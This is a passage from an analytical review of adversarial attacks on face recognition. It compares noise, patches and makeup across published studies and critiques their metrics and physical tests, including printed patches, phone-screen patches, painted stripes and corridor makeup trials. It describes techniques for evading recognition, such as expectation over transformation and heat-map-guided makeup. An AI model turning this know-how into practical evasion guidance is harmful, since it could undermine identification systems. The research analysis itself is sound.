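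A year later, Hu and colleagues tested Adv-Makeup again and found that even PGD beat it. On LADN, PGD averaged 26.1 percent success and Adv-Makeup 15.8 percent, down from 44.8 percent in the earlier paper. Yin and colleagues had masked the noise in that paper, which could have weakened it, but the mask is unlikely to explain the reversal because the noise results hardly changed without it. PGD had averaged 28.9 percent with the mask, and MI-FGSM went from 29.1 to 31.4 percent.

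Adv-Makeup lost its original lead when other researchers tested it. The change in target identities discussed earlier may account for some of the difference. Neither paper states its ε, so the masked noise may also have had a looser limit that made up for its smaller area.

### Patches with a single surrogate

Li and colleagues compared all three attacks, and patches did best. Their own patch method, Adv-Inpainting, averaged 39.7 percent on LFW. The best older patch method, TIDIM, averaged 27.6 percent, compared with 15.8 percent for MI-FGSM noise and 13.8 percent for Adv-Makeup. But one patch, an adversarial spectacle frame from 2016, averaged only 5.5 percent.

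The patches covered at most 7.6 percent of the picture, while the noise could change each color value by at most 0.2 (ε). That limit equals 51 on the usual 0–255 scale if color values run from 0 to 1, or about 26 if they run from −1 to 1, as some models require. Both are looser than the usual limit of 16, so a tight limit can't explain why the noise did badly.

The patch attack's lead over whole-picture noise may come from its better optimization method rather than from the patch. Inside the patch, Li and colleagues ran TIDIM, a noise method that combines momentum with input diversity and translation invariance. Their whole-picture attack, MI-FGSM, used only momentum. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a combination similar to TIDIM's raised the success of whole-picture noise on CelebA-HQ from 29.8 to 43.1 percent. Running TIDIM both inside the patch and over the whole picture would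 have separated the two effects.

Adv-Makeup was also handicapped, because its meta-learning needs several surrogates and can't work as designed with ArcFace alone.

Some of the numbers also look wrong. The patch method GenAP and the spectacle frame have the same success rates against FaceNet on two datasets, 8.20 percent on LFW and 12.20 percent on FFHQ. GenAP's rates against CosFace and MobileFace are both exactly 10 points higher on FFHQ than on LFW. These patterns could be coincidences, but copying errors seem more likely, and they would affect the results that Adv-Inpainting is compared with.

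A second set of tests used CosFace as the surrogate. On LFW, TIDIM patches averaged 25.3 percent, while Adv-Makeup and MI-FGSM each averaged about 16 percent. TIDIM patches' lead over basic noise therefore doesn't depend on using ArcFace as the surrogate, although these tests have the same mismatch in optimization.

### Noise against makeup on the whole face

The comparison by Hu and colleagues favors makeup less than the paper's conclusions suggest. On CelebA-HQ, TIP-IM noise averaged 45.3 percent and AMT-GAN makeup averaged 44.9 percent, effectively a tie for a sample of 1,000 photographs. AMT-GAN led by 6 points on the 332 photographs from LADN.

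The averages don't show how much the results varied between models. On CelebA-HQ, AMT-GAN succeeded against IRSE50 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent for TIP-IM. Against FaceNet, TIP-IM succeeded 40.7 percent of the time and AMT-GAN only 16.6 percent. Either attack could have looked clearly better in a test on only one of these models. TIP-IM is normally also optimized to make the photograph a worse match for its own subject. If it was here, part of its noise served a goal that the test didn't measure.

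Hu and colleagues also submitted altered photographs to two commercial services, which return a confidence score from 0 to 100 for whether two pictures show the same person. On Face++, the makeup attack AMT-GAN averaged 64.6 and the best noise attack, TIP-IM, averaged 62.0. On Aliyun, AMT-GAN averaged 53.5 and the best noise attack, TI-DIM, averaged 32.4. These scores measure similarity rather than attack success, but they suggest that makeup's advantage over noise depends on the service.

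Sun and colleagues found a much larger gap, with DiffAM averaging 77.9 percent over both datasets and TIP-IM 50.1 percent. However, all their noise results match those of Hu and colleagues to the second decimal place, so Sun and colleagues evidently copied them instead of repeating the experiments. They tested DiffAM on a different photograph of the target from the one used to compute the attack, which makes impersonation harder. It is unclear whether the copied results met the same condition.

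The table by Wang and colleagues is better evidence for DiffAM, because their own method competes with it and they had no reason to favor it. Their DiffAM results differ from the original ones on every model, so the numbers apparently come from a separate run. DiffAM still beat TIP-IM by 23 points on CelebA-HQ and 29 on LADN.

However, that table seems to combine results from different protocols. Its PGD results agree with those of Hu and colleagues to within a tenth of a point, but its TIP-IM results do not. Against FaceNet on LADN, TIP-IM succeeded 15.1 percent of the time in Wang and colleagues' table and 63.5 percent in Hu and colleagues'. Unaltered CelebA-HQ photographs matched the target 10.4 percent of the time in Wang and colleagues' table and 6.2 percent in Hu and colleagues'. The size of DiffAM's lead is also uncertain, because the reproduction described earlier reached less than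 half of DiffAM's published success rate on CelebA-HQ, even with the same lenient thresholds.

### Which orderings recur

Two papers with different authors found that DiffAM outperformed TIP-IM, which makes this the best-supported ranking of makeup over noise. It doesn't cover noise methods developed after 2021. CLIP2Protect, the makeup method that works from a text prompt, also beat TIP-IM on average in both papers, by 9 to 16 points depending on the dataset and the table.

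The ranking of AMT-GAN (makeup) and TIP-IM (noise) changes between datasets. In the table by Wang and colleagues, TIP-IM led by 8 points on CelebA-HQ and trailed by 19 on LADN. These results therefore don't show that makeup in general transfers better than noise, even on these four models.

The 2016 spectacle frame did worse than MI-FGSM noise in both papers that tested it, with lower success on four of their five datasets in the main tests and roughly equal success on the fifth. This is consistent evidence that early patches transferred poorly, but it doesn't apply to patches that use a face generator or a better search.

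Adv-Makeup, Adv-Inpainting and Flux-Guard each came first only in the paper that introduced it. Later tests contradict Adv-Makeup's result, and the comparisons here include no independent test of the other two. The ranking of patches against makeup depends entirely on two papers, which disagree, and each puts its own method first.

Papers also differ in how they categorize the methods. Li and colleagues count TIDIM as a patch attack, while Hu and colleagues count TI-DIM, a closely related method, as noise. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective uses of adversarial images, puts TIP-IM and AMT-GAN in the same group, "structured local perturbation". It puts Adv-Makeup, which changes only the area around the eyes, in a different group for natural-looking changes such as makeup. A claim that makeup beats noise therefore depends partly on which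 methods a paper puts in each category.

According to the survey, no single design for protecting photographs dominates, and claims of robustness are hard to compare because studies use different models, datasets and preprocessing. The survey recommends benchmarks that include switching to another recognition model and trying to restore the original picture.

### Why the attacks have no common budget

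A fair comparison would let each attack change the image by up to the same amount. Noise has a per-pixel limit, a patch has an area limit, and makeup has neither. Researchers could impose one numerical limit on all three, but the result would depend largely on which limit they chose.

If the attacks were compared at equal PSNR, noise might well do best, though it would leave heavy grain across the face. AMT-GAN's PSNR of 19.5 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 27 per color value. TIP-IM's 33.2 decibels correspond to a change of less than 6, so it matched AMT-GAN's success on CelebA-HQ while changing the pixels about a fifth as much. At AMT-GAN's PSNR, the ε for noise could rise to 27, close to the 32 at which even plain MI-FGSM almost always dodged recognition in the earlier experiments.

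If no pixel value may change by more than 16, noise is unaffected, but a patch can no longer redraw an eyebrow, and dark red lipstick becomes a faint tint. If instead only 7.6 percent of pixels may change, the patch is unaffected, but noise must leave more than nine tenths of the picture unchanged. Makeup would have to shrink to something like eye shadow.

A limit based on how noticeable the changes are to people would be better. Researchers could strengthen each attack until, say, 20 percent of viewers pick out the altered photograph, and then compare success rates. The test would need real viewers rather than numerical measures, given the survey evidence described earlier.

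The results would also depend on what viewers are asked. Lipstick fails immediately if they have to spot any difference from the original, but it may pass if they only have to say whether a photograph looks suspicious, while speckle may not. Somebody choosing a holiday photograph to post might only care whether they still look like themselves. A single scale can't settle these differences because they depend on what the altered picture is for.

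### What image-quality scores miss

The problem with SSIM is clearest for patches. If a black rectangle of 50 by 100 pixels, the largest patch that Li and colleagues allowed, covered the eyes in a 256 by 256 photograph, the SSIM would still be about 0.90. SSIM is an average over small windows, commonly 11 pixels wide, and only about 10 percent of them would touch the rectangle. Even if those all scored zero, the rest would score 1. The resulting average is higher than the published SSIM of either makeup method, which is 0.886 for DiffAM and 0.787 for AMT-GAN.

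If the rectangle changes the values beneath it by 128 on average (root mean square), its PSNR is about 17 decibels, worse than DiffAM's 20.5. The two measures therefore differ on which picture is closer to the original, and neither accounts for the fact that a viewer would see the rectangle at once.

Noise and makeup also rank differently depending on the quality measure. Of the five groups, only Hu and colleagues report quality scores for both. TIP-IM, which uses noise, did better than the makeup attack AMT-GAN on PSNR (33.2 against 19.5 decibels) and SSIM (0.921 against 0.787), while AMT-GAN did slightly better on FID (34.4 against 38.7). Hu and colleagues take the FID result as evidence that arranging a perturbation naturally matters more than keeping it small. That may be true, but a difference of about 4 points on one measure is weak support, especially since TIP-IM did better on the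 other two.

Li and colleagues give quality scores for patches and makeup but not for noise, and Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also leave noise out of their quality tables. These papers provide almost no measurements to support the common claim that noise looks worse than makeup, though the claim may match what people see.

Quality scores also vary between papers for the same method. Hu and colleagues report an FID of 4.2 for Adv-Makeup, but Li and colleagues report 93.4 on LFW and 105.7 on CelebA. Li and colleagues' figures make its eye shadow look about as disruptive as a GenAP patch, which scored 92.6 on LFW. DiffAM's SSIM is 0.886 in its own paper and 0.591 in the one by Wang and colleagues. Different photographs, image sizes or software could cause such gaps. Quality scores therefore can't be compared across papers.

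### How the model under attack affects the ranking

How the attacks compare also depends on which recognition models the researchers choose. *FaceSec* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined this by attacking five recognition systems with four kinds of perturbation: PGD noise over the whole image, a patterned spectacle frame, stickers on the cheeks and forehead that covered about 20 percent of the image, and a face mask with a grid of colors.

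The experiments also varied what the attacker knew. To test the value of knowing a system's architecture, they used a surrogate with the same architecture but different training data. To test the value of knowing the training data, they used a surrogate trained on the same data but without the same architecture. Whenever the architecture was unknown, the surrogate was an ensemble of several other architectures. Knowing the architecture helped the attacker significantly more than knowing the training data.

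This matters for the five comparisons above because attacks transfer more easily when the surrogate and the unseen model have similar designs. Yin and colleagues credit IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace to the ArcFace paper, and FaceNet to an earlier one. That shared background may help explain why, in Hu and colleagues' tests, MI-FGSM succeeded on 45.8 percent of CelebA-HQ photographs against IRSE50 but only 2.6 percent against FaceNet. FaceNet's larger input size, which changes how it samples the noise, is probably another reason. An average over the four models gives most of the weight to three that are fairly similar.

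The face mask was usually the most effective type of perturbation, even against models trained to resist attacks. Its pattern is coarse because the attacker chooses only a small grid of colors, which the software enlarges and fits to the mask. A strong attack therefore doesn't need fine detail if it covers a large and important part of the face.

Patches also vary so much that a defense against one doesn't work reliably against the others. One existing defense trains a model on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles. In earlier work, it improved one system's robustness to spectacle frames by 80 percent, but Tong and colleagues found that it failed against the face mask.

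ArcFace tended to be more robust than the other architectures. Open-set systems, which compare embeddings and can handle people who weren't in the training data, were more vulnerable than closed-set systems, which choose from a fixed list of people they were trained on. All the recognition models in the five comparisons are used as open-set systems. Attack success also depended heavily on the combination of perturbation and architecture, which is a reason not to rank the three attacks in a single order.

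Later experiments give mixed results on how well resistance to one attack carries over to another. Li and colleagues computed Adv-Inpainting patches on ArcFace and FaceNet and tested them on two models trained to resist bounded noise. The patches succeeded 52.3 and 35.5 percent of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that training against noise leaves a model unprepared for changes to facial features.

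The DPA results complicate that explanation, because bounded noise also succeeded against resistant models more than half the time. The two tests used different models and thresholds, so their success rates can't be ranked against each other. The StyleAT defense also helped against a diffusion attack that wasn't used in its training.

Newer recognition models may change the rankings again. The public models in the five comparisons all date from 2019 or earlier. In the alignment experiments described earlier, plain MI-FGSM rarely succeeded at dodging newer models, while the version computed through the alignment step still often worked. The difference between these two versions of the same noise attack was larger than the difference between noise and makeup in several of the older tables.

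## From image files to cameras

An attacker who edits an image file controls every pixel the recognition system receives, while one who walks past a camera controls only their own appearance. The picture also depends on where they stand, how they hold their head and how the room is lit, and they have to prepare the perturbation before knowing any of this.

### What survives the lens

Bounded noise has no direct physical form. In ArcFace's template the eyes are about 35 pixels apart, and adults' pupils are roughly 63 millimeters apart, so one pixel of the aligned crop covers about 1.8 millimeters of skin. To reproduce the noise, an attacker would have to tint thousands of spots that size slightly lighter or darker and keep each one aligned with its pixel. In the digital tests described earlier, a shift of half a pixel, roughly a millimeter on the face, undid most of MI-FGSM's success on some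 models. A small turn of the head moves the skin further than that. Some of the noise also lies on the background, so marks on the face can't reproduce all of it.

Cameras also lose fine detail. The two cameras in an experiment at Ben-Gurion University sent full-HD video at ten frames per second and at most 1,280 kilobits per second. That leaves about 16 kilobytes for each frame, which would take up 6.2 megabytes uncompressed. The system's face detector accepted faces as small as 15 by 15 pixels, and at that size one pixel covers about a centimeter of the face.

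A patch worn on the face stays in the same place relative to the eyes when the head moves. Its large changes in color also remain visible when the picture is dim or slightly blurred. Researchers have printed patches since 2016, when Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues put them on spectacle frames (*Accessorize to a Crime*). But a printer can't reproduce every color on a screen, the lighting and the camera's sensor change the colors again, and a sticker bends with the skin.

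Many attacks therefore penalize *total variation*, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels of the patch p:

TV(p) = Σ √( (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² ).

The total variation penalty is low for broad areas of one color and high for speckle, so it favors designs that survive printing and blurring. Other methods simulate the physical changes, and Wei and colleagues describe two of them in their survey. PadvFace models color errors, bending stickers and changes in lighting. Face3DAdv renders the attacker's head in 3D and concentrates on the views that matter most.

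A makeup generator produces only an image of makeup. An artist applying that makeup to a real face can copy the color of the lipstick and the position of the shading, but not the faint pixel changes that the generator may have added. When Yin and colleagues tried Adv-Makeup on a real face, they in effect turned the makeup back into a patch, because they attached the eye shadow as a tattoo patch, according to *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021).

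### Averaging over simulated views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard way to prepare for unknown conditions, *expectation over transformation* (EOT). The attacker simulates many views of the altered object and optimizes the average result. For an image classifier, this means finding the altered picture or surface x′ that maximizes

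E[ log P(y | v(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(v(x′), v(x)) ].

Here v is a randomly chosen view, E is the average over such views, and P(y | ·) is the probability the classifier assigns to y, the class the attacker wants. The second term penalizes visible differences from the original x, where d measures the color difference and λ sets its weight. For a face patch, the first term becomes the average of cos( f(v(p)), f(t) ), where v(p) shows the attacker wearing patch p in view v and t is a picture of the target identity.

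In this invented example, the similarity threshold is 0.30, and an attacker compares two patches in three simulated views.

| Patch | Facing the camera | Head turned | Dim light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An attack optimized only on the frontal photograph would choose A, which fails as soon as anything changes, while EOT, which compares averages, chooses B. Averages can also be misleading, since similarities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.14 have the same average as B's but cross the threshold only once.

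The attacker can't compute the average over all possible views, so each step uses a random sample of them. Athalye and colleagues rendered 40 views per step, at least eight of them new, and traced the gradient back through each rendering to the object's surface. Tracing the gradient is fairly simple because, for a given view, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colors plus a constant. Their simulation varied the distance, rotation and lighting, and for printed objects it added camera noise and the printer's color errors.

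Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from many angles. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 percent of its photographs and labeled it correctly in 2 percent. It labeled the baseball an espresso in 59 percent and labeled it correctly in 10 percent. Athalye and colleagues had full access to the classifier, so the experiment tested changes of view but did not test transfer. They also found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, which is another reason EOT suits patches better than faint noise.

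EOT is designed for attacks that must work through a camera, but it may also help them transfer to an unseen model. Input diversity, which varies the picture in a similar but more limited way, already helps noise attacks transfer.

### A printed patch and a patch on a phone

The clearest measurement of that second benefit comes from a printed patch. *EAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) computes impersonation patches for the area around the eyes, starting from the target's features. At each step, it randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the picture and computes the gradient at several image sizes.

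In digital tests on CelebA-HQ, with one surrogate and a false-accept rate of 0.1 percent, patches without these additions impersonated the target on an average of 60.5 percent of attempts across 16 other models. The random movements raised this to 87.9 percent, and adding the range of sizes raised it to 91.2 percent. The test may have been easy, because all 16 models came from the same software collection and used the same training objective. When the researchers instead kept one architecture, MobileFaceNet, and varied the training objective, EAP averaged 81.0 percent.

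Before printing, the patch had no clear advantage over noise on commercial services. Liu and colleagues submitted altered files to five services and recorded each one's confidence, from 0 to 100, that the altered face matched the target. When both attacks were computed on the same single surrogate, whole-picture noise limited to about 8 on the 0–255 scale averaged 58.0 on CelebA-HQ and 61.7 on LFW, while the EAP patch averaged 57.5 and 55.0. Computing the patch on 21 surrogates raised its averages to about 69 and 68, but the researchers didn't test noise computed on the same 21.

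For the physical test, Liu and colleagues printed patches on a compact photo printer and photographed the wearer with a phone. At one of several positions, the patch computed on 21 surrogates scored above 70 on all five services. They report that it scored higher than TAP, the older patch method, at every position. They tested only one attacker and one target identity, so the test is a demonstration and does not give a success rate. A plain print of the target's eyes would have been a useful control, because pasting the target's features into the image file had already averaged 66.2 on Face++, compared with 70.3 for EAP with one surrogate.

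Displaying a patch on a phone screen avoids the need to print it. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) computed dodging patches on ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, displayed them on a phone held near the mouth, and tested them on a commercial face recognition camera whose workings they didn't know. Five volunteers each received five patches per method and tried each patch five times, for 125 trials per method.

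The new patches stopped the camera from identifying the volunteer in 56 percent of trials when made with the total variation penalty and 48 percent when made without it. Three older methods succeeded in 24 to 28 percent. The researchers argue that smoothing matters less on a screen because there is no print to degrade, but the smoothed patches did better both on the camera and in the tests on Face++ and MobileFaceNet. The difference on the camera was only about ten trials out of 125, and repeated trials with five people aren't independent, so chance could explain it. Still, the results don't support dropping the penalty.

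A phone also hides part of the face. Leonenkova and colleagues note that the system still identified people when the phone's screen was black, white or randomly patterned. This suggests that the optimized pattern mattered, but they don't give rates for these controls.

Kaznacheev and colleagues printed a forehead patch and tested it on people wearing it. The patch usually made the wearer's face more similar to unrelated people than to the wearer's own reference picture. But those trials used ArcFace, which the researchers had queried while designing the patch. They tested unseen models only with image files, so it remains unclear whether the worn patch would also transfer to those models.

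### Stripes painted on the face

Face paint lies between patches and makeup, since it covers a large area, as makeup does, but clearly isn't cosmetic. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a single design that would help anyone avoid recognition. They considered only stripes and chevrons, described by their colors, width and angle, and excluded stripes too narrow to paint.

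The attack uses the surrogate's gradient to adjust these few numbers instead of thousands of pixels, so the search has little room to overfit. In simulation, designs sometimes worked better on another model than on the one used to compute them. They also tolerated small errors in color, width and angle, which usually changed recognition accuracy by less than one percentage point, but by about four points for three of the ten models.

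The researchers then painted the faces of 20 people and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. They set the thresholds on photographs of the bare faces. The table shows how often, in percent, each model matched photographs of the same person. The chevrons came from a search on TransFace and the stripes from a search on the IResNet50 trained on real faces, so each design was made without gradients from the other nine models in its column.

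| Recognition model | Bare face | Random pattern | Optimized chevrons | Optimized stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet18 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| IResNet50 | 99.4 | 95.7 | 80.1 | 82.9 |
| IResNet100 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| IResNet50, synthetic faces (IDiff-Face) | 98.6 | 90.7 | 78.7 | 77.6 |
| IResNet50, synthetic faces (SFace) | 98.9 | 90.2 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6 | 90.0 | 55.3 | 62.1 |
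| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5 | 90.8 | 48.7 | 62.3 |
| SwinFace | 99.7 | 98.5 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
| TransFace | 100.0 | 97.1 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| EdgeFace | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| Average | 99.5 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |

Accuracy averaged 79.1 percent for the chevrons and 82.8 percent for the stripes across the nine models that supplied no gradients. However, the researchers appear to have chosen these two designs partly for their scores on all ten models in an earlier simulated test. An attacker who couldn't measure success on the target model might have picked a less effective design.

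In the simulated test, an AI image generator had painted the designs onto photographs from LFW. The chevrons had lowered average accuracy to 26.2 percent, and accuracy on IResNet100 to 11.7 percent, compared with 95.0 percent on real faces. Simulation greatly exaggerated the designs' effect but ranked the three in the same order, so it may help to choose between them. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the consistent lighting and high image quality of the real-face test, which made recognition easier. The paint lowered the similarity scores, but often not enough for them to fall below the threshold.

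Several participants also said that Face ID no longer unlocked their phones while they wore the paint. This would not be surprising, because a phone that protects payments needs a strict threshold, which makes dodging easier. The paper gives no count of attempts and no comparison with random paint.

### Natural makeup in a corridor

The Ben-Gurion study used makeup chosen to look ordinary. The researchers began with digital versions of conventional cosmetics in everyday colors, rather than generating a face with makeup and then trying to copy it. An artist could therefore apply whatever the search produced.

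The surrogate was FaceNet. For each participant, the method computed the gradient of a loss that compared the participant's photograph with other photographs of them and with one of somebody else. The size of the gradient at each point gave a *heat map* of the regions that most affected identification. The researchers digitally added makeup to the most important region and repeated the process until FaceNet no longer recognized the face. A makeup artist then reproduced the result by hand.

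The unseen model was a 100-layer ArcFace network. In the digital test, the adversarial makeup prevented both models from recognizing any of the 20 participants, while both still recognized everyone in random makeup. The random makeup was slightly more intense on average, as measured by colorfulness, so heavier makeup doesn't explain the difference.

For the physical test, ten women and ten men aged 20 to 28 walked along a corridor past two cameras, once without makeup, once in random makeup and once in adversarial makeup. Guetta and colleagues calculated each participant's recognition rate as

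R / (R + D),

where R is the number of frames in which the system recognized the person and D the number in which it detected a face but didn't recognize the person. The average was 47.57 percent without makeup, 33.73 percent with random makeup and 1.22 percent with adversarial makeup.

This is good evidence that natural makeup designed on one model can work on another through a real camera. The same people served as their own comparison, and the drop was far larger than the one from random makeup. (One passage of the paper calls the ArcFace network the surrogate, which would mean that there was no transfer. It is probably a slip, because the rest of the paper names FaceNet and the same passage gives FaceNet's input size.)

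The experiment shows much less about how often the method would work elsewhere. Frames from one walk resemble each other, so the effective sample is 20 people, not thousands of frames. Even if the makeup had kept all 20 from triggering an alarm, it could still fail for up to about 14 percent of the wider population, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Random makeup also had inconsistent effects. The system recognized one participant in 49.52 percent of frames without makeup and 54.46 percent with random makeup, but another in 34.74 percent without makeup and only 4.39 percent with it. Some of this may be variation between walks.

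The corridor was also a favorable setting for dodging. The system failed to recognize bare faces in slightly more than half of the frames, so a typical similarity must have been close to the threshold, and a modest drop would cause most of the remaining matches to fail. In the camouflage experiment, the bare faces matched almost every time, so the paint had to lower the similarity much further. The 100-layer network in that experiment has a similar design to the one in the corridor, but it still recognized 95 percent of the painted pairs. Personal makeup may work better than a universal pattern, but the difference in how often bare faces matched could explain much of the gap. A fair test would film both in the same corridor, with several recognition models.

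### Hiding the face from the detector

Unlike the best-known anti-surveillance makeup, the phone-screen and natural-makeup attacks were meant to defeat recognition while the system still detected a face. In the corridor study, frames without a detected face didn't count.

The artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. His first designs targeted the Viola-Jones face detector, which predates deep neural networks. It searches a picture in 20 to 25 scoring stages for expected patterns of light and dark, such as dark eyes on either side of a lighter nose bridge. Harvey explains in *CV Dazzle* that hair and makeup that reversed these contrasts could keep a face below the detector's threshold. The project's page lists results for five designs on four versions of the detector, and the designs blocked detection in 19 of the 20 combinations.

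Blocking detection also blocks recognition, because the system has no face to align and compare. This may be where the confusion began. Harvey wrote on his original thesis page that the makeup could "prevent face detection, tracking and recognition". But the designs never had to change an embedding, and they stopped working once the detector changed. *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (2016) describes CV Dazzle images in which Facebook's detector still found the face. It also points out that investigators can force a detection by pasting features from other faces over the covered parts. Harvey considers the early designs obsolete and has advised against using them since 2016.

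People repeat the advice whenever there are new protests. During the demonstrations of 2020, Digital Trends' *‘Dazzle’ makeup won’t trick facial recognition. Here’s what experts say will* corrected it with Harvey's help. In October 2026, The Indian Express reported that the actor Richa Chadha had urged protesters in India to confuse facial recognition by drawing extra eyes and lips or colored patterns on their faces. The newspaper cited both CV Dazzle and the Ben-Gurion study as precedents, although the first targeted an old detector and the second a recognition model. It also warned that detecting a face and identifying it are different tasks, and that the study hadn't shown that just any unusual makeup would work. Outlook India's *Fact-Checking Richa Chadha’s Anti-Facial Recognition Makeup Guide* was less careful. It described CV Dazzle as a way to scramble recognition models and repeated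 some of Harvey's style tips, which he says apply only to Viola-Jones.

The Indian Express also quoted the university's claim of a success rate "as high as 98 percent". That figure apparently refers to frames in which the system failed to recognize the participant, and by the same measure the participants had a success rate of 52 percent without makeup. Neither experiment tested drawn-on eyes and lips. With the nearest equivalents, the random makeup and the random paint, the systems still recognized most of the faces they had recognized bare.
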